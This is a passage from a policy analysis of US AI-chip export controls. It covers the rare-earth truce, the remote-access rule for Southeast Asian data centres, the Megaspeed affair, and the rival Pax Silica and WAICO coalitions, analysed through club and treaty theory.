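The AI Overwatch Act may change less than its supporters hope. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips of Blackwell quality. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have such chips. H200 sales could apparently continue under licence. By Downs and colleagues' measure, that part of the bill is shallow for now. It would matter more if a president wanted to offer China better chips in a trade deal.

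### Rare earths for the Affiliates Rule

The United States has already traded one of its controls, the Affiliates Rule. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. A listed company could avoid the restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, closed this gap by covering any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent. A company owned 30 percent by one listed party and 20 percent by another is therefore covered.

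In October China widened its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. It claimed authority over technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, much as the United States controls foreign products that contain American parts. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. On 30 October he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, under which both governments suspended their new rules. The table shows what each government has done since.

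| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends the October rare-earth controls for a year, and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends the rare-earth suspension to 10 January and the minerals suspension to 27 January |

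Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the extension in September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS gave no substantive reason besides the truce extension for delaying the Affiliates Rule again, and that it put off addressing the public comments on the rule. In the meantime, a company on the Entity List can still buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

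China used its chokepoint in critical minerals effectively. Its export controls helped make Washington back down, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China has paused its ban on exporting these minerals to the US but kept other controls on them. Its separate ban on exports to American military users also remains in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

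Barrett's model suggests that two states can sustain a bargain like this fairly easily, since each can quickly see what the other does and restore its own restrictions. The truce has survived some strain. On 16 November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the minerals suspension. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

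The two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the defence bill becomes law by the time the truce expires in January, Trump will have less freedom to offer China advanced chips, because he could not lift a statutory ban as easily as he changed the rules for the H200. The Affiliates Rule is only a regulation, so he could keep suspending it in exchange for rare earths.

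## Rented chips in Southeast Asia and the remote access rule

While 600,000 licensed H200s sat in Hong Kong, Chinese developers were already renting time on newer American chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and receiving only the results over the internet. American controls had stopped most chip shipments to China, so part of China's demand moved to countries where the chips could still go. This is the same leakage as in the ten-state example, except that the host states had not refused to join anything. Until late 2026, the United States had not clearly forbidden these rentals.

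### How the demand moved

The October 2023 rules required a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. They did not state whether a chip in a Malaysian company's data centre counts as being "for" the Chinese company that rents it. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that it does not, because they said that remote use of someone else's computers is not an export if no technology changes hands. Companies relied widely on those opinions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

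Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, as National Law Review (2026) recounts. Chinese developers got computing power they could not buy, the host states got investment, and Nvidia got sales. At least one leading Chinese model seems to be a product of this trade. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites a White House statement that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

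American authorities also suspect some buyers of diverting chips to China. Renting appeared to be lawful, which reduced the need for diversion. Diversion and renting are hard to tell apart from the outside because both begin with an ordinary sale to a data-centre company in the region.

### What the host states and operators earned

Sales records are a poor guide to where the chips went. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, but that sum includes some of its revenue from Taiwan and China. In early 2025 Singapore's government disclosed that customers billed there had provided 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter, while goods delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent. Global companies often centralise their invoicing in Singapore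 and have the goods sent elsewhere.

The investment figures are easier to interpret, although they measure different things.

| Country | What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Data-centre investment attracted since 2021 | nearly $100 billion |
| Malaysia | Data-centre and cloud projects approved, January–September 2026 | 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) |
| Malaysia | Data-centre investment, January–September 2025 | $4 billion |
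| Thailand | Data-centre investment, January–September 2025 | $9 billion |

The first row comes from CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* and the second from The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The two 2025 figures are United Nations estimates, which placed both countries among the world's top recipients. They are much lower than Malaysia's own totals, probably because governments count projects when they approve them, and companies may build them years later or not at all.

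It is unclear exactly how much of this depends on Chinese customers. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysian law does not require operators to disclose their end users, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also includes ordinary cloud services that need no advanced chips. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, has said that the largest cloud companies there are mostly Western and use their capacity mainly for themselves. If so, the Chinese business is concentrated among local and regional operators.

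For those operators a single contract can matter a great deal. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, and banks had agreed to provide about $500 million of credit for the project. Malaysia as a whole has less at stake. The Malaysian bank CIMB modelled a bad case in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. It found that Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. For comparison, the government expects the economy to grow by about 5 percent in 2026.

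### Chinese subsidiaries and the guidance of May 2026

Chinese companies could also try to buy chips for their own subsidiaries in Southeast Asia. The 2023 rule required a licence for this, but the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its worldwide licensing system in January 2025. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the new system, it was unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

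According to Quartz (2026), the question for BIS was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licences. BIS took a year to answer with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, which confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the company operates.

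The guidance let data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing equipment that had already arrived, until further notice. It also did not restrict rentals, so a Chinese company that could not own a Blackwell chip in Malaysia could still rent one there from a Malaysian or Singaporean company.

### Megaspeed

One such supplier, Megaspeed, turned this gap into a political issue. The Singapore-based cloud company began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. It and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures given in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China. The company denies this and says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

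According to the official timeline in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), American officials opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and learned that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. By then news had broken of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned to his post on the day of the listing.

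The department listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out that a listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime.

Singapore's police and customs had opened their own inquiry into suspected false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. They learned of BIS's interest in the same company, Megaspeed, only around June, when BIS asked to inspect its goods and documents, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore then asked the United States for help with the server maker Supermicro but received little. It gave Alice Huang a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information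 to the police and barred her from returning.

Malaysia was even slower to investigate. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because no foreign authority had supplied credible evidence or made a formal request. Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company, and by 18 November Malaysia was investigating. Japan had also waited for American evidence in the Toshiba case, but this time the US government had been slow too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, and President Donald Trump replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid "a blowup with China", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

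### The rule of 16 November 2026

Four days after Huang resigned, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access. Because the rule is interim, it took effect on 19 November, before the comment deadline of 19 January 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

The rule created two separate licence requirements.

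| | Remote access | Five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What requires a licence | Chips for a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP | Advanced chips, and servers containing them, sent to or within the country |
| Exemption for US-headquartered companies | None | Yes, if the supplier reports the shipments every month |
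| Other main exemption | Systems used only to rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports them | A few existing licence exceptions |

A company counts as coming from a D:5 country or Macau if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Officials decide applications under both requirements case by case. Data centres that were already giving such companies this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence if they want to continue.

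The exemption in the last column splits the market in Southeast Asia. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring new chips into Malaysia without a licence, as long as their suppliers include the shipments in the monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The Diffusion Rule would have caused a similar split within the EU.

BIS said the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Most of the reported rentals and diversions took place in the four Southeast Asian countries. Fedasiuk called Brazil the outlier and suggested it may be on the list because of its growing computing capacity and its loose rules on disclosing who runs a business. BIS can add more countries later.

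### How low the threshold is

The table converts 12 million TPP into Nvidia hardware, using National Law Review's estimates for each chip, and compares it with the Diffusion Rule's low-volume allowance.

| Hardware | Exceeds 12 million TPP | Fits within the Diffusion Rule's 26.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chips | 758 | 1,699 |
| B200 chips (Blackwell) | 334 | 747 |
| B300 chips (newer Blackwell) | 223 | 498 |

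The new threshold is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance, but the two measure different things. The allowance was the number of chips that one buyer could import in a year without a licence. The threshold applies to the chips that customers from D:5 countries and Macau can use, whoever owns them and whenever they arrived. It covers those customers' combined total, so a data centre that rents 200 H100s to each of four Chinese companies is over the limit.

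Nobody trains a leading model on 758 H100s. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would need

10²⁶ ÷ (758 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or a little over four years,

to complete a run at the threshold in Biden's executive order. BIS therefore covers far more than frontier training, including many companies that only run finished models.

A low limit makes it harder to avoid detection by splitting a job. BIS also counts "linked data centres" as one if they share resources and workloads, even if the link is only digital. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators might still need no licence if it did not combine them. The separate clusters would be useless for training one large model, but they could answer users' questions, because each cluster can do that independently.

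The rule is also stricter than the old understanding operators had been following. Nvidia limited its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offered. A partner with 2,000 B200s could therefore rent 980 of them to Chinese customers. Those chips total about 35 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold that now requires a licence.

### Making the chip seller ask

Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to check their customers, but the new rule puts the first duty on the chip seller, which must find out whom the data centre serves. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the seller must collect information on the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, because BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through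 restructurings and spinoffs. If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the seller is legally presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

This gives chip sellers a role much like that of correspondent banks. It also addresses the seller's loss of influence once the chips are delivered. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer, so an operator that takes on Chinese customers years later has to apply for a licence itself. The seller must warn the operator of this at the time of sale.

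Some data centres will struggle to answer. Colocation operators provide the building, power and cooling for their tenants' machines, and may know little about who uses them. Many have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. As with the American draft of 2024, operators have to check all their customers to find the few that the rule covers.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent Blackwell chips in Virginia. The unfinished 2024 draft would have required American providers to identify such customers. This gap is less serious than the one in Malaysia, because officials can more easily monitor a domestic data centre and can order it to cut off a customer. It is still awkward to explain to a Malaysian operator that has lost the same customer because of the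 rule.

### What the host governments did

"We are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries," Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. He added that companies in Singapore must comply with the foreign controls that apply to them, that the government would act against any that used the country to get around such controls, and that it could help with American checks on the chips used there.

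Singapore held this position before the rule, telling its parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Its own export law follows the multilateral regimes, and Russia has blocked one of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, from adopting controls on advanced computing chips. The offer of inspections was not new either, since Singapore had let BIS inspect Megaspeed in June 2025. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the offer committed Singapore to little it was not already doing.

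A later proposal could deepen cooperation between Singapore and the United States. On 24 November Wong said that the two governments were working out a way to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This would suit both sides fairly well, because Singapore would keep its reputation as a trading hub without policing China's companies for the United States, and American officials would get evidence they can't collect alone. But it depends on both governments sharing information, and Wong said that the United States had not provided everything Singapore had requested.

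Malaysia told its companies to comply with the US requirements. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," Johari said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. He planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements, but he thought the United States, as the producer, should also check the buyers. The government also promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies on the Entity List.

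Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own rules, and since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country. On 12 November 2026, before the American rule appeared, Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He later narrowed this to chips under American control. The legislation is not due in parliament until 2027, and the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

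The small national loss that CIMB estimated helps explain why Malaysia did not resist. Refusing to cooperate would have protected some operators' Chinese contracts but put at risk the chip supply of every data centre in Malaysia that is not American-owned. The choice would have been harder if China had offered comparable chips for the same data centres.

The Thai, Indonesian and Brazilian governments seem to have said little in public. Thailand and Indonesia may also find it harder to help. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore said that Thailand has not fully implemented its export control framework, while Indonesia has no dedicated framework and relies on scattered customs and trade laws.

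When BIS decides on licences for the five countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS, which gives all five governments a reason to improve both. A Thai operator's application could fail partly because of its government's weak supervision, so the operator has a reason to press for reform. FATF's grey list works in much the same way.

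### Operators, Nvidia and Beijing

The rule had effects before any licence was refused. Chinese companies rushed to book overseas capacity in the days before it appeared, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). After it appeared, some of the bankers financing Aolani's project stopped issuing credit, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. An executive at another cloud provider complained that the 90 days were running out and nobody knew how to apply for the new licence.

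Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. It then went further than the rule required, and by late November had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, although companies there could still apply for licences. CNA's account, taken from the Financial Times, relies on three unnamed people and does not establish whether the halt is temporary. Singapore's deputy prime minister said on 27 November that his government had not confirmed the halt.

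If the reports are right, this is the kind of de-risking that banks practise. Chip companies normally have less reason to do it, but Nvidia can currently sell the same servers elsewhere, and another suspicious customer after the Megaspeed affair would have been very damaging. Nvidia might become less cautious if demand weakened. In the meantime, the halt would also affect buyers with no Chinese customers, such as telecommunications companies and research institutes that want to own their chips.

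China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in Chinese companies' business with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Beijing has not yet announced the countermeasures it threatened. Its interests are mixed, since a shortage of rented Nvidia chips pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei's, as Beijing's own limits on H200 imports do.

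### Does BIS have the power?

BIS used to tell companies that selling computing power was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that guidance. According to Fedasiuk, the Commerce Department considered such controls as early as the mid-2000s but stopped when its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority.

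The Remote Access Security Act would give officials the authority to restrict foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS had lobbied for the bill, and opponents could cite that lobbying as a sign that the bureau doubted its own powers.

The rule's legal basis is probably strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for goods when the exporter knows of a forbidden use, and this requirement can cover rented chips because they also have to be exported. The legal basis is weaker for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on 19 November. They have exported and changed nothing since then, so it is hard to see which act needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift.

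BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from 2023. It now reads that year's rule as covering any data centre where a Chinese company is the exclusive or main user, with more than half of the total computing power, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had been there all along without anyone noticing. Nvidia's 49 percent limit falls just below this threshold, so the company may have feared such a reading, though it could have had other reasons. Operators who relied on the old opinions have a fair complaint, since BIS still had those opinions on its website in June 2026.

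A court may never decide the matter, because the companies best placed to sue, operators and chip sellers, need licences from the bureau they would be suing. The defence bill might settle it sooner if it keeps the White House's provisions on foreign data centres.

### Enforcing it abroad

Fedasiuk considers the rule a major step but expects its success to depend entirely on enforcement. BIS cannot inspect a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's permission, and it now has to examine ownership chains that may run through several countries. Sellers will do some of this checking, but they rely on what data centres tell them. A determined customer can also hide its ownership, as some bank clients do. Large contracts are easier to check because renting thousands of chips requires financing, engineers and regular payments, all of which leave records.

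*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations. Barrett's test is whether Washington would carry out these threats. Withholding chips is credible while other buyers are queuing for them, and American cloud companies could still serve the country under their exemption. Import restrictions are less credible because they would raise prices for American buyers and strain relations with governments that Washington is trying to win over to American technology. Too heavy a threat could also push the region towards Chinese suppliers.

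The greater doubt is whether Washington will enforce the rule and keep it. Officials outside BIS wrote it, but BIS must enforce it, and BIS is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary had opposed Bessent on Chinese access to chips. The administration has also traded controls away before. It suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths, and one analyst told CNA that the remote access rule could be a "fresh bargaining chip" with Xi Jinping. Malaysia is writing a disclosure law, and operators are deciding whether to give up Chinese customers for good. Both would be cautious about taking these steps if they expected the next summit to make them unnecessary.

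## Pax Silica: a coalition that offers benefits to its members

The remote access rule works as a threat, because companies may be unable to buy chips if their governments tolerate evasion. The United States has also tried to attract governments with benefits. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that supply or want the chips, minerals and energy behind AI. Benefits can overcome free riding, but only if outsiders cannot get them and members must do something burdensome in return.

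### How a club makes joining pay

The economist William Nordhaus developed this idea for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price at home and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because customs officers could not easily measure that.

Nordhaus tested the club in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Without a tariff, the only coalitions that held together cut emissions very little. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, few regions joined even with a 10 percent tariff. The penalty for outsiders therefore has to grow with the burden on members.

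Members must also be able to impose the penalty at little cost to themselves. A small tariff can leave the country that charges it slightly better off, so members have little reason to waive it. Withholding chips usually costs members more than charging a small tariff.

Governments had already used trade in this way in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt.

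Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the restrictions worked because they stopped production from moving to non-members and made staying out more costly with every country that joined.

The ten host states illustrate both effects. Suppose members also stop their customers from renting in states without checks, so that members lose no business and joining costs only the checks. To make cooperation harder, let the checks cost 3 instead of 1, and let each outsider lose 0.5 in trade for every member. A state gets a benefit of 1 from its own checks, so when there are k members, staying out saves it 2 but loses it 0.5k in trade. Every state therefore prefers to stay out when there are fewer than four members, but once there are more than four, every outsider prefers to join and the group grows to ten.

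Barrett calls this a tipping effect. The negotiators made it safer to ratify early by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified. Members had a good reason to carry out their threat to cut off trade, because doing so protected their own manufacturers from competitors outside the treaty. They hardly ever had to carry it out, and every member state of the United Nations joined.

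Protecting the ozone layer was a fairly easy case, since only a few companies made the chemicals that damaged it and substitutes were being developed. The trade restrictions were not enough by themselves. India and China joined only after rich members had agreed, in 1990, to pay into a fund for poorer countries' extra costs.

### What Pax Silica's members promise and receive

Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that they promised to cooperate on advanced technology, keep the AI industry supplied, and respond together to unfair practices such as dumping. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies" and not to isolate any country.

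Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India soon followed. Ten more signed in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU that week, hoping for more resilient chip supplies and new opportunities for European business, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

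Governments have signed three texts. The membership figures for the first two come from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | To cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | To favour growth over strict AI regulation |
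| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | What they need to protect, and to set up working groups |

The founding seven signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, along with Qatar, the UAE and India. Signatories will together protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to the full text reprinted by Tulsa Today. The declaration defines sensitive technology as goods, software and know-how that would give "hostile actors" a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and communications networks.

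The State Department proposed five working groups, which Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, lists:

- policies that encourage innovation
- AI adoption in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The San Francisco Declaration contains no trade restrictions, deadlines or penalties. Signatories stress the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each government to decide what those policies are. The founding declaration is also non-binding.

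The benefits are also modest. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who convenes the coalition, announced a consortium of investors in March. In June he promised a "Pax Pass", which would speed up customs processing for members' AI goods passing through Panama, according to The National. None of these benefits guarantees members a supply of AI chips, which is the benefit outsiders would miss most.

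Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some Indian commentators called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The coalition has many of the members it would need to do this, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. But Taiwan, where TSMC makes most leading chips, had only guest status, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

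But a club that gives benefits just for signing gives its members no reason to do more than sign. If each of the ten host states got a benefit of 1 for joining and did not have to check customers, all ten would join and none would check. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, probably in part because it requires so little of them.

Pax Silica may still adopt more demanding terms. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group does better if the keenest states agree on demanding terms first and admit others later, because reluctant members water down the terms. Pax Silica took in many members before it had any such terms. The San Francisco Declaration may partly correct this, since ten governments went ahead without the other signatories, and a smaller group would agree on common controls more easily.

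### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has a rival organisation with a broader membership, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November.

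Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO has a founding treaty, a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Any state may join. WAICO has 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. No G7 country or EU member state was among the original signatories, according to *Waico*, a column in The Business Times. However, China invited the European Commission to join in October, according to Zerkalo.az, which relayed a report from Brussels.

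In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) described WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South". He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI under human control, and criticised governments for "overstretching the national security concept", a clear reference to American controls.

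Xi did not limit these offers to WAICO members, so they are not club benefits in Nordhaus's sense. A developing country could apparently send its officials to the training without joining. China may still gain from the offers. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will adopt Chinese standards.

### Joining both

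Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It was still the only country in both when RUSI, a British think tank, published *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* in October. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan doesn't make the core technology it wants, so it needs suppliers in both the United States and China and wants to help write the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev argued in Shanghai that every state should be able to build its own AI infrastructure.

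Money may also have mattered. Kazakh and Chinese organisations signed more than 70 commercial deals worth over $15 billion during the Shanghai visit, according to RANE (2026). A government negotiating on that scale had good reason not to refuse WAICO membership, though this does not show that membership was a condition of the deals.

In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials wrote that countries could not be part of both the Pax Silica Declaration and initiatives whose expectations conflicted with American ones. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote. An American official told Reuters that the letter's message was "you can't have it both ways". The draft did not name China.

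The State Department had not publicly adopted the letter's position by late August, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). According to bne IntelliNews (2026), Kazakhstan resisted the idea, as did Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO and wants closer ties with the United States.

Expelling Kazakhstan would do the United States more harm than good. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025, and its uranium made up 28 percent of deliveries to American civilian reactors. Kazakhstan also has minerals that the United States wants to stop buying from China. Nordhaus's penalty works because members lose little by imposing it, but here the United States would lose a supplier it had just recruited.

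The case for requiring members to choose sides is stronger for data centres and advanced chips than for mines, because a partner that shares standards or infrastructure with China could expose sensitive technology. But Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to computing power or controlled technology. An exclusivity rule would therefore require members to give up something of value now to prevent a conflict that might arise later.

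Other governments also want to keep their options open. The political analyst Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue", but asked whether countries should bet on Trump policies that might not last, according to GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026). Governments gained another reason for caution in June, when the Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to disable access to its newest models for all foreign nationals, with no exception for Pax Silica members. The EU responded by stressing its digital sovereignty, and a UAE official said his country's goal was "strategic autonomy", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

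### What membership did for Singapore and the Netherlands

Singapore, a founding member of the American coalition, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Within a day, BIS released the rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries. Three of those four, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, belong to WAICO, the Chinese coalition.

BIS had a reason for this, since it was responding to the risk of diversion, which a signature does not reduce. But if membership has no effect on access to chips, it gives governments no reason to do more to prevent diversion. The licence exception that BIS created in 2024 is closer to a real club, because governments have to adopt matching controls to benefit. A similar exemption for Pax Silica members that track chips and share records with BIS would give Singapore something to work towards. The working group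 on safe harbours and security hubs could perhaps propose one.

Part of the difficulty is that the State Department runs the coalition while the Commerce Department controls the licences, so Helberg can invite governments to join but cannot promise them chips.

The Netherlands is a member of Pax Silica too, but it opposes the MATCH Act, which would force it to align its export controls with American ones. These positions are consistent because Pax Silica's founding declaration does not oblige the Dutch to stop ASML from selling or servicing machines in China. The Netherlands also did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Investment opportunities and faster shipping through Panama are unlikely to make up for losing much of ASML's business in China.

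Pax Silica does not offer enough to secure ASML's cooperation, so Congress is turning to a threat. Expelling the Netherlands from the coalition would be no substitute, because the United States needs ASML's cooperation far more than the Netherlands needs the coalition's benefits.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a more demanding club in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that would use it peacefully.

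Members of O'Keefe's proposed coalition would make three commitments. They would regulate the development and use of the most advanced AI within their own borders to reduce risks to the public and global security. They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, including with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together, partly through export controls on AI hardware, to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts.

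This is closer to Nordhaus's design than Pax Silica is, because a state that wanted the chips would have to accept safety rules. It also resembles the Montreal Protocol, with export controls in place of the trade restrictions and shared benefits in place of the fund that brought in India and China. A host state such as Malaysia would know what it had to do to keep its supply of chips.

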